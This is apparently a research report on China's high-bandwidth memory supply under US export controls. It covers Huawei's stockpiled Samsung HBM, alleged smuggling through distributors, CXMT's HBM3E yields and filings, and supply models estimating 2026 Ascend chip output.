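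Sales fell again after the controls. Samsung warned in January 2025 that the controls would temporarily restrict its HBM sales, according to EMEA Tribune's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in first quarter*. Chiang and Strom report that the value of multi-chip packages exported from Samsung's main production sites fell by 62.3% between December and January, compared with 29.8% for SK Hynix. This category includes other memory as well as HBM.

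The controls were only one of several causes of the fall in exports. A rush of Chinese orders in December would explain why Samsung's exports fell so much further, but South Korea's exports of these packages to Taiwan, where TSMC joins HBM to processors for Western customers, also fell, by 51.1%. Some of Samsung's customers were also waiting for an improved version of HBM3E.

Broader statistics suggest the same but are even less specific. South Korean chip exports to China fell 22.5% year on year in January 2025 and 31.8% in February, according to trade ministry figures reported in Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump*, which attributes the decline largely to the HBM controls.

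Samsung's annual sales in China are a poor basis for estimating the country's stock of Samsung HBM. They rose by about 22.7 trillion won ($16 billion) in 2024, and The Korea Times reports that analysts and industry officials widely credit HBM for the growth. At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses to estimate smuggling, a 16 GB stack costs $240, so all 11.4 million Samsung stacks would have brought in $2.7 billion, or about 17% of the increase. Even at twice that price, they would account for only about a third of it.

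TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) more plausibly attributes the growth to Chinese consumer subsidies and a recovering memory market, and notes that the sales total includes phones, televisions and displays. Samsung's average memory price also rose by about 63% in 2024. Its sales could have grown strongly with or without a large stockpile of HBM.

Together, these records make purchases of several million stacks plausible. They aren't precise enough to show whether the total was 13 million or, say, 9 million, and that difference greatly affects how long the stock could last.

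### How long the stock could last

Epoch AI estimates what Huawei had left at the start of 2026 by subtracting the memory it had already used. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei then made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. The finished chips contain 6.08 million stacks. Epoch AI also assumes a packaging yield of 80%, so one chip in five fails and its stacks are lost. The calculation is:

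stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

stacks left = 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million

further 910Cs = 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

The result is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so modest changes in the inputs change it a lot. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The dates are based on the assumptions that Huawei keeps making 50,000 910Cs a month, roughly its 2025 rate, and that no smuggled memory arrives.

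| Change | Stacks left at the start of 2026 | Further 910Cs | Stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million | 280,000 | June 2026 |
| 70% of the stock went to Huawei | 1.5 million | 150,000 | end of March 2026 |
| 90% of the stock went to Huawei | 4.1 million | 410,000 | September 2026 |
| Packaging yield of 70% | 1.7 million | 150,000 | end of March 2026 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 3.6 million | 410,000 | September 2026 |
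| Original stock of 11.4 million | 1.5 million | 150,000 | end of March 2026 |
| Original stock of 10 million | 0.4 million | 40,000 | January 2026 |

With the other inputs unchanged, the stock would have run out by the end of 2025 if China had bought only 9.5 million stacks, or if Huawei had received only 58% of the 13 million. A low packaging yield means both that Huawei has already used more memory and that it will get fewer chips from the rest.

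The stock would last much longer if Huawei's share and the yield were both higher than Epoch AI assumes. At 90% each, there would be enough left for about 560,000 chips, or 11 months of production. Huawei could also stretch the stock by making fewer 910Cs and more 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM, so when the stock runs out depends partly on which chips Huawei chooses to make.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast an earlier shortage, with China running out of foreign HBM and HBM limiting its chip production by the end of that year. This appears to conflict with their own count. They estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest of both years' chips are 910Bs, the finished chips contain about 7.9 million of the 13 million stacks, leaving about 5 million.

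Most of this surplus disappears under Epoch AI's assumptions of an 80% share for Huawei and an 80% packaging yield. Huawei would then have had about 0.6 million stacks left at the end of 2025, enough for 60,000 more 910Cs. A total of 13 million stacks is therefore consistent with both the forecast of an early shortage and Epoch AI's later date. Much of the difference between them depends on whether chips from early and mid-2024 used stacks from the same 13 million.

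The estimate of how many stacks are left depends on when the count begins. Epoch AI describes the stacks as bought in the last few months of 2024, so it deducts only those used in chips made after that. But Reuters found that Chinese companies were already stockpiling early in the year, so some stacks could have gone into chips shipped in 2024. Samsung allegedly sold 7 million of them in December, which was probably too late for those chips, but some of the other 6 million could have been used.

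Neither calculation uses a count of the memory left in Huawei's warehouses. An inventory figure from Huawei or a packaging firm would be much better evidence than a more elaborate model. The estimates support the view that the stock was running low by 2026, but without such a figure they don't establish even the half-year in which it ran out.

### Memory that arrived after the controls

Some sellers allegedly kept supplying China through the gap in the rules for HBM packaged with a weak processor. In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie alleged that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design company, which shipped it to China in such packages. They considered the shipments technically legal. They cited a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the controls took effect as evidence.

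Higher revenue fits the allegation but doesn't prove it. A distributor's revenue can also rise because of higher prices, sales of other products, or a large legitimate order. Customs records that matched particular shipments to memory later found in Ascend chips would be much stronger evidence.

Epoch AI nevertheless uses both companies' revenue to estimate how much HBM arrived this way. It treats monthly revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled memory, converts it at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. The estimate for 2025 is enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs, which would have left the same amount of stockpiled memory for 2026. This raises the estimate of further 910Cs from 280,000 to 430,000 and would allow production at 50,000 a month to continue until September 2026 instead of June.

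Running the calculation backwards gives the value of the memory. With a packaging yield of 80%, 150,000 910Cs need 24 million gigabytes. If this is 80% of the memory that entered China, the total was 30 million gigabytes, worth $450 million at the assumed price. That is 1.9 million stacks of 16 GB, or about a seventh of the original stock.

The estimate could be too high or too low. If CoAsia sold memory to Faraday and Faraday resold it, both companies would record revenue from the same stacks, and adding the two would count them twice. Ordinary growth above the chosen baseline would also be counted as smuggling. But the method misses any memory that arrived through other firms. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

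The type of smuggled memory is also uncertain. The allegation concerned HBM2E, which suits the 910C, while Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E in both 2025 and 2026. It estimates enough smuggled memory in 2026 for 80,000 950DTs, which need memory at least as fast as HBM3. If smugglers mostly supplied HBM2E, it could extend production of the 910C but could not be used in the 950DT.

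By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. They credited their own disclosures with ending it, but added that smuggling might continue through other sources.

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (November 2026) suggests that smuggling adds to China's supply of high-bandwidth memory. It drew on interviews with smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. A Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Many stacks are damaged before a buyer can use them.

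The earlier price is consistent with Epoch AI's assumption, since an HBM3E stack of 24 to 36 GB would cost $360 to $540 at $15 per gigabyte. The later price is roughly $110 to $170 per gigabyte. If the distributors had charged that much throughout 2026, the same revenue would represent enough memory for only 7,000 to 11,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. This correction is probably too large, because the broker quoted a price inside China, after intermediaries had taken their profit, and that price applied only late in the year. Still, rising revenue can reflect higher prices as well as larger volumes.

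At $4,000 a stack, memory could cost more than the rest of the chip. 한 (2026), in *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, calculates that the six to eight stacks in a typical AI chip would cost $24,000 to $32,000. The four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the whole chip. Buyers would pay this much only if they badly needed HBM and couldn't get it for less. But HBM is also scarce worldwide, so the export controls may not explain the entire price increase.

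The Information also reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If this is true, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese suppliers to meet its needs for that chip. Having customers buy the memory would also make diversion harder to measure, because their purchases wouldn't appear among Huawei's.

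The Information's report said the extent of the smuggling was unclear, and Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. One broker's price is some evidence that HBM was scarce in China in late 2026, but it can't show how many stacks were being smuggled in.

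## What filings and production reports show: CXMT's high-bandwidth memory

Once the foreign stock is gone, Huawei can get HBM only from smugglers or Chinese factories. The leading Chinese maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). CXMT rarely discusses its HBM in public, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources and bank analysts. The company's stock-market filings provide a partial check.

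Zhu Yiming, founder of the chip designer GigaDevice, started CXMT in 2016 with the city government of Hefei. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) trace CXMT's technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents from a later owner and hired experienced engineers from Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. This gave it a head start in ordinary DRAM. But Qimonda collapsed four years before SK Hynix made the first HBM chip, so CXMT couldn't learn how to make HBM from Qimonda's patents.

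### From HBM2 to HBM3E

In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, published in late 2025, Zakaria placed CXMT at HBM2, more than two generations behind the leaders, and expected it to start making HBM3 in 2026. At about the same time, the trade press reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to produce a steady supply of HBM3 with eight memory dies per stack, and was having even more trouble with twelve. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3, because its customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

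At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, a trial run before customers approve the product. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and could begin using it in commercial products in 2027.

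Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter, that between 20% and 30% of the chips met specification. One of them said limited production would begin within two months. CXMT had sent customers both a standard design and an updated one with changes meant to raise the yield. It was going ahead despite the low yield because Chinese chip designers couldn't get enough advanced memory elsewhere.

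Production may have started on schedule. Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass production of HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%, according to 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. Two days earlier, Nomura had put the yield at about 25%. 장 also reports that a 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai, where CXMT will stack and package HBM, has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Unless the plant opened early, CXMT must have stacked its first HBM3E elsewhere, probably in smaller numbers.

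Downing wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Mass production could still have started that month, since a new line may make very little at first. The November date depends on inquiries by one bank, Morgan Stanley. 快科技 (*国产HBM3e内存终于量产了*, 2026), 장 and 林 (*長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*, 2026) all relay the bank's note, so they add no independent evidence.

Even if Morgan Stanley is right, CXMT remains behind Samsung, which was already expanding sales of HBM4 in July 2026 and had sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E.

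### Why HBM is hard for CXMT

Because of export controls, CXMT lacks some of the machines it needs. It also lacks experience, but that comes with practice, and a missing machine can hold a company back for much longer. The table is based mainly on Zakaria's assessment of each manufacturing step.

| Step | Main obstacle | Generation most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the memory cells | Controlled machines | HBM4E |
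| Etching the cells and vias | Controlled machines, with Chinese alternatives | None |
| Making faster transistors | Experience | HBM3, through delay |
| Thinning and bonding the dies | Experience and materials | HBM3 and HBM3E, especially with twelve dies |
| Making the base die | Access to advanced processor factories | HBM4 and HBM4E |

CXMT makes large dies on an older process. DRAM makers call their successive manufacturing processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, each with smaller memory cells than the last. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to make most of its 2026 output on its fourth-generation process, G4, which is roughly equal to 1z. Zakaria considers 1z good enough for HBM up to HBM3.

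An older process makes larger memory cells, and the vias in an HBM die take up more room, so the die is larger and more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and 80% of dies of one size have none, only 64% of dies twice that size will have none. The real difference is smaller because spare memory cells can replace some defective ones. But HBM dies have to meet stricter performance requirements, so a die that would pass as ordinary memory can fail as HBM.

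The most advanced DRAM factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. CXMT instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and builds up each fine pattern in several steps. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV raises yield by 3% to 5% in advanced processes and removes 20% to 30% of the manufacturing steps.

Micron made DRAM without EUV through its 1b process, so Zakaria expected CXMT to manage the same. The next process, 1c, would be extremely difficult without EUV, which would hold CXMT back at HBM4E. The lack of EUV makes HBM3E more expensive for CXMT to produce but doesn't prevent CXMT from making it.

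CXMT may already have gone further than this. In September 2026 it announced mass production on its fifth-generation process, G5, without EUV. 虎嗅网's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026) places G5 near 1c because half the distance between repeated lines in one part of the memory array is 11.95 nanometres. Wang and colleagues had called G5 equivalent to 1a, two steps behind 1c.

The two labels are hard to compare because rivals' process names don't refer to the same measurement. G5 looks less advanced when judged by the shape of the capacitors that store the data, which are 45 times as deep as they are wide. Zakaria gives a ratio of 40 for the old 1x process and estimates of about 60 for the newest processes.

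G5 fits at least 50% more dies on a wafer than G4, but that count includes defective dies, and CXMT hasn't disclosed the yield. 虎嗅网 reports that CXMT's cost per bit was still higher than its three larger rivals'. The first products on G5 were memory for phones, which is easier to make than HBM. The announcement therefore shows that CXMT can print finer patterns than many people expected, but not that it can make HBM dies on G5 at a reasonable cost.

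US rules restrict machines for etching vias, but Chinese companies make their own. Zakaria says current vias are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can etch holes 1 micrometre wide and several hundred micrometres deep. Zakaria concludes that etching won't hold CXMT back.

That conclusion is more convincing for the technology than for the quantity of machines. By Zakaria's own figures, China meets only about 15% of its advanced etching needs with domestic machines. Converting many ordinary lines to HBM requires many via-etching machines, so a shortage could still slow a factory's expansion.

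CXMT also had trouble with high-κ metal gates, a combination of materials that lets the transistors around the memory cells switch faster without leaking current. Reports said that switching to these gates had lowered its yield. Zakaria thought CXMT mainly needed practice, because China already makes most of the necessary tools. G5 uses these gates, so CXMT seems to have got them working, at least in memory for phones.

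A stack of twelve dies has to fit into about the same height as a stack of eight, so each die must be thinner. Thinner dies bend and crack more easily, and heat has to escape through more layers. Wang and colleagues note that even the leading makers still have trouble with cracking and heat in twelve-die HBM4 stacks.

There are two common ways to bond the dies. Samsung and Micron place a film between them and press them together with heat, one die at a time. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This is faster and carries heat away better, but does less to keep thin dies flat.

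Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method, but Wang and colleagues consider this unsettled. If CXMT is adopting the method, it needs a suitable moulding compound. SK Hynix developed its compound over several years with the Japanese company Namics, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT would probably need years to develop an equally good one with a Chinese supplier.

Export controls didn't cover bonding machines when Zakaria wrote, and CXMT can draw on the experience of Tongfu Microelectronics, a large Chinese packaging company. Bonding will therefore probably delay CXMT and lower its yield, but it probably won't stop CXMT at a particular generation.

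All data passes through the base die, so its speed limits the bandwidth of the whole stack. Up to HBM3E, memory makers can produce this die on their own DRAM lines. For HBM4, the leading makers have turned to processor manufacturers such as TSMC, whose transistors are faster. SMIC struggles to go beyond 7 nanometres without EUV.

CXMT could still make a slower HBM4. Micron used a base die made on a DRAM process for its HBM4 and met the JEDEC standard, though Zakaria estimates that this approach reduces bandwidth by about 10%. A base die made on a 12-nanometre logic process would also work. The export rules would probably allow TSMC to make base dies for CXMT, but people Zakaria spoke to thought TSMC might refuse for political reasons. The base die is therefore more likely to make China's HBM4 worse than to prevent China from making it.

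### What the yield figures measure

Wang and colleagues estimated in June that 35% of CXMT's memory dies for HBM3 passed the test at the end of wafer production, and that 70% of the eight-die stacks assembled from those good dies worked. At those rates, about 24.5% of all dies would end up in working stacks, or about 30 working stacks for every 1,000 dies.

These figures are model inputs, not factory measurements. Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle, but in their model most of the loss occurs before stacking begins. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only to 35%, while raising the die yield to 85%, the lower end of the normal range for a mature 1z process, would raise it to about 60%.

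Yield would be lower for taller stacks. If 70% of eight-die stacks work, each bond succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, 59% of twelve-die stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

The other published figures are close to 25%, but it's not clear that they measure the same thing.

| Source of estimate | Product | Yield | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | CXMT's HBM3, eight dies | about 25% | Dies that end up in working stacks, modelled |
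| Reuters's sources, October 2026 | CXMT's HBM3E | 20% to 30% | "Chips" that meet specification, stage not given |
| Nomura, December 2026 | CXMT's HBM | about 25% | Yield after final testing |
| Morgan Stanley, December 2026 | CXMT's HBM3E | about 40% | Stage not given |
| Reuters's sources, October 2026 | SK Hynix's HBM | about 70% | Stage not given |

The "chips" in Reuters's figure could be single dies or finished stacks. If the 20% to 30% yield covers the whole process, it agrees with the model. If it covers only dies, and 70% of the stacks made from them work, the overall yield is 14% to 21%. If it covers only stacking, and 35% of dies pass beforehand, the overall yield is 7% to 10%. Output could therefore differ about fourfold depending on what the figure covers.

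Morgan Stanley's and Nomura's figures could also both be right. If 40% of dies pass and about 63% of the stacks made from them work, 25% of the dies end up in a usable product. The banks may instead have different sources. Until one of them explains its figure, the increase from 25% to 40% is weak evidence that CXMT has improved.

If the 25% and 40% yields both cover the whole process, CXMT would get 60% more working stacks from the same wafers at 40% than at 25%. Compared with a company with a 70% yield, it would use 2.8 times as many dies per working stack at 25% and 1.75 times as many at 40%.

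The comparison with SK Hynix is somewhat more reliable because the same two people gave both figures and probably meant the same stage. But SK Hynix doesn't publish its yields either. 快科技 cites earlier reports that Samsung and SK Hynix began with HBM3E yields of only 10% to 20% in 2024. That would make 40% an impressive start, but it's also unclear which stage those earlier yields refer to.

According to 林, Morgan Stanley reports that CXMT aims for an overall yield of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. If CXMT started with the losses in Wang and colleagues' model, it couldn't reach this target by improving stacking alone. Even a 50% yield would require 71% of dies to pass if 70% of stacks worked. That is about twice the die pass rate in the model.

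Yield also depends on how good a chip must be to pass. One of Reuters's sources said that in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. If CXMT accepts slower stacks than SK Hynix does, its yield at SK Hynix's standard would be lower than the published figure.

The source didn't say which aspect of performance fell short. If it was bandwidth, the fastest HBM3E delivers about 1.23 TB/s per stack and HBM3 about 0.82, so a stack closer to HBM3 would deliver less than about 1.02. At HBM3's speed, a stack provides a third less bandwidth for decode than the fastest HBM3E, but twice as much as each HBM2E stack in an Ascend 910C. Chinese chip designers could find such memory very useful even though it doesn't match HBM3E's performance.

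### What the stock-market filings add

In December 2025, CXMT applied to sell shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, where it has since listed. Its prospectus is better evidence about past sales than any anonymous account, because auditors checked the figures and investors can take action over false ones.

Wang and colleagues calculated from the filings that ordinary DRAM, of the kinds used in computers, servers and phones, brought in about 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue of roughly $8.6 billion. That leaves about $86 million from everything else. If all of it came from HBM at $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, CXMT sold 5.7 million gigabytes, or about 360,000 stacks of 16 GB. That is less than 3% of the 13 million foreign stacks that China is thought to have bought.

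The result is approximate, because the 99% is rounded and CXMT may have sold its HBM2 for less. It is still strong evidence that CXMT was a very minor supplier in 2025, whatever its yield. We can't infer much from it about late 2026, because CXMT hadn't begun trial production of HBM3E in the period the accounts cover.

CXMT also stated in the prospectus that it wanted to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion), with 20.5 billion for production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion for longer-term research. Wang and colleagues found no HBM project among these plans and no mention of HBM at all.

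CXMT may still have had an HBM project. Its net profit in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.8 billion, more than it planned to raise from investors, so it could pay for HBM without their money. New DRAM lines can also make dies for HBM. CXMT has good reason to say little, because if it announced an HBM project at a particular factory, its American suppliers would know that they need a licence to equip it.

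The audited accounts and the anonymous reports rarely contradict each other, since they cover different periods and facts. The accounts are reliable about revenue but contain no yields. Reuters's sources gave yields and a schedule, but nobody outside the company can check them, and CXMT didn't respond to Reuters's request for comment. However, Reuters found its own sources for a plan that The Information had already reported, and Morgan Stanley later gave a start date consistent with it. The evidence for HBM3E production is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its yield.

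Later accounts could provide a better test. Chinese listed companies must publish their annual reports by the end of April, but two months of limited HBM production in 2026 may be too small to show up in CXMT's results. If CXMT reaches volume production, HBM should begin to affect its revenue in 2027, although the company might not report it separately.

### Ordinary memory pays well too

CXMT has a financial reason not to hurry into HBM production. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. HBM therefore has to sell for more than three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and stacking adds further cost.

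The memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM unusually profitable. CXMT's average price rose by 63% in the third quarter of 2025, 68% in the fourth and about 57% in the first quarter of 2026, a 4.3-fold increase in nine months. Its operating margin reached about 70%, although its production cost for standard server and computer memory was more than 30% higher than its rivals'. Wang and colleagues concluded in June that ordinary DRAM earned CXMT much higher margins than HBM did.

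Morgan Stanley expects world DRAM supply to fall about 17% short of demand in 2026 and 15% short in 2027. Ordinary memory is therefore likely to stay profitable, and CXMT will continue to give up profitable sales of it with every wafer it moves to HBM.

HBM prices have also risen, at least on the black market. If a wafer holds three times as much ordinary memory as HBM, the ordinary memory would have to sell for $37 to $57 per gigabyte to bring in as much revenue as HBM3E at the Shenzhen broker's price of $110 to $170. CXMT couldn't expect to get the full black-market price, and HBM costs more to make, so the break-even price is lower. But the shortage may have made HBM worth producing even at a poor yield, which was less clear in June.

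The government may push CXMT towards HBM in any case. Hefei provided 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of the original project, and its investment companies kept funding CXMT through nearly a decade of losses. State investors still hold well over 30% and have shown they will accept a long wait for profits. China's leaders also want domestic AI chips that don't depend on foreign memory.

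Wang and colleagues include government influence in their forecast and expect CXMT to devote a growing share of its wafers to HBM in 2027 and 2028. This is a political judgement and doesn't come from the filings. CXMT's decision to start production at a low yield is consistent with that judgement, but high prices or customer pressure could explain it equally well. Alibaba owns nearly 4% of CXMT, and its subsidiary T-Head is testing the HBM3E.

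The conflict between profit and policy should ease as CXMT grows. Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, reports that CXMT's profits give it more resources for HBM. Nomura expects CXMT's total capacity to rise from 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026, and to about 600,000 in 2030. With more wafers, CXMT can increase HBM output without making less ordinary memory. But it still has to get the machines and learn to use them well.

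### Other Chinese makers

XMC, a contract chipmaker in Wuhan that belongs to the same group as the flash-memory maker YMTC, is the other company most often linked to Chinese HBM. Corporate records that became public in 2024 describe a planned XMC line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month, less than 1% of CXMT's total wafer capacity. The plan is not evidence that XMC has produced any HBM. XMC has experience bonding wafers together but isn't a major DRAM maker, so it might stack dies that another company supplies.

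Press reports in 2024 also described a Huawei-led group of Chinese companies trying to develop HBM. The group included Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM maker on the US Entity List since 2018. Another possible supplier is SwaySure, a Shenzhen DRAM company with ties to Huawei, which BIS added to the list in December 2024. Downing found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November 2026, which suggests that none of these companies had yet changed the overall supply.

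YMTC could become important later because future HBM may need a kind of bonding similar to its Xtacking technology, which joins a wafer of memory cells directly to a wafer of control circuits. According to 林, South Korean media report that Samsung and SK Hynix have licensed Xtacking for their flash memory and that Beijing is considering export controls on it. If these reports are right, China is ahead in one skill that HBM may require. But bonding two wafers of flash is simpler than bonding a dozen or more thin DRAM dies.

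### Who makes Huawei's memory

Huawei's brand names for memory, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, don't identify the manufacturer. Huawei could design the base die and the connection to the processor, buy the DRAM dies from another company, and pay a packaging firm to stack them.

Downing's report that Huawei was shipping its own HBM doesn't prove that the company has a domestic supply of true HBM. The shipments could have been HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR, which may be a kind of LPDDR, and CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities. The 950DT's HiZQ 2.0 is the more important case.

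CXMT is an obvious candidate to make Huawei's HBM dies. Wang and colleagues expect it to work with Huawei on custom HBM that departs from the JEDEC standard, which could make up for slower dies. 快科技 supposes that the HBM in a recent Huawei conference paper is such a custom design and that CXMT sells a standard version to other customers. If so, tests of CXMT's standard HBM3E may understate the performance of the memory it could make for Huawei. Even then, a design paper wouldn't show who manufactured the dies.

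The 950DT's published memory bandwidth is 4 TB/s, probably from four stacks, so each has to deliver 1 TB/s. Four stacks at HBM3's speed would reach only 3.3 TB/s. CXMT's standard HBM3E would have to perform about halfway between HBM3 and the fastest HBM3E, which is the upper limit of what Reuters's source described. A custom design with more data wires could reach the same bandwidth with slower dies.

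The stack capacities are also consistent with CXMT memory. The smaller 950DT has 24 GB per stack, which matches eight 24-gigabit dies, and the larger has 36 GB, which matches twelve. CXMT already makes 24-gigabit dies for phones, but it has more trouble with twelve-die stacks, so the smaller version would be easier to build with Chinese memory. Korean HBM3E comes in the same two sizes, however, so the maker can't be identified from capacity alone.

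The timing makes it less likely that CXMT supplied the first stacks for Huawei's 950DT. Huawei scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter of 2026, and CXMT apparently began mass production only in November. Huawei would have needed memory earlier to assemble and test the chips. Trial production could have supplied a small number of stacks, but a large early shipment of 950DTs would suggest that Huawei used Korean dies or had another supplier that isn't publicly known.

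Huawei reportedly plans to use mostly Korean memory in the Ascend 960DT, which also suggests that the company will continue to depend on foreign dies. Chinese chip designers in general would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it, according to Wang and colleagues.

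## What supply models show: from memory stacks to chips and tokens

Nobody outside CXMT knows how many working HBM stacks it made in 2026. Analysts estimate the number by starting with the wafers that the company sets aside for HBM and working through each later step:

stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that pass ÷ dies per stack × share of stacks that work

chips = stacks × Huawei's share ÷ stacks per chip × share of finished packages that work

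Multiplying the number of chips by the bandwidth of each gives total bandwidth, which matters most for decode. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if five inputs are each 20% too high, the result is about two and a half times the correct value.

### From wafers to chips

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that number to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. This growth would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

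Epoch AI uses these numbers in its own model, with two timing adjustments. It treats each figure as CXMT's year-end rate, not its average for the year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. A chip finished in December therefore contains memory from a wafer started in July, when CXMT was still far below 30,000 wafers a month. Together the adjustments cut the 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

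Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Under these assumptions, Huawei would have enough memory in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs of the smaller, 96 GB version.

The yields from Wang and colleagues' model nearly reproduce this figure. The table also assumes a 125 mm² die, about 500 dies per wafer, and the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses for the 910C.

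| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for chips finished in 2026 | 30,000 × 12 ÷ 4 | 90,000 |
| Dies | × 500 | 45 million |
| Dies that pass | × 35% | 15.8 million |
| Stacks assembled | ÷ 8 | 2.0 million |
| Stacks that work | × 70% | 1.4 million |
| Stacks for Huawei, including XMC's | × 85% | 1.2 million |
| Finished 950DTs | ÷ 4, then × 80% | about 235,000 |

Yield is the least certain input. Morgan Stanley reported a 40% yield for CXMT's HBM3E. If that figure covers the whole process and had applied all year, the same wafers would make about 380,000 chips. At a whole-process yield of 7%, the lowest reading of Reuters's figures, they would make fewer than 70,000. Timing also affects output, which would be about a third higher with a lag of three months instead of five and wafer starts rising steadily through the year.

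Later reports suggest that 240,000 is too high. With a five-month lag, the memory in these chips has to come from wafers started before August, and CXMT apparently began mass-producing HBM3E only in November. Huawei could have reached 240,000 with domestic memory only if CXMT or XMC had been making a custom design for it in volume months earlier, and nobody has reported that.

### The mix of chips in 2026

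Domestic HBM goes into only a small part of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The bandwidth column shows the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated bandwidth, in exabytes per second (1 EB/s is a million TB/s).

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory close to LPDDR, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 1.20 EB/s |
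| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 1.38 EB/s |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.96 EB/s |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.32 EB/s |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 3.86 EB/s |

Half of the chips have no HBM, but they provide less than a third of the bandwidth. Chips with foreign HBM provide 44% of it, and those with domestic HBM provide 25%. Without HBM from CXMT and XMC, Huawei would make a sixth fewer chips in 2026. Losing all memory from CXMT could reduce production by far more, because CXMT may also make the memory for the 950PR.

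Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. The match is weak evidence about HBM, because half of the total comes from another press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 units of the 950PR. Even if the number of 950DTs were wrong by half, the total would still be close to 1.5 million.

The figure of 80,000 chips with smuggled memory is a guess based on two distributors' revenue, but Epoch AI's assumption about the type of memory has some support. Wang and colleagues believed in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 through foreign offices and partners in third countries. HBM3 is fast enough for a custom 950DT design. Some of it allegedly travelled inside partly assembled modules, from which the buyers recovered the stacks.

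### Huawei and Nvidia

Epoch AI compares Huawei and Nvidia in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's calculating speed as a multiple of an H100's. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million, so Huawei's output by this measure is just under 4% of Nvidia's. The share could be as high as 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

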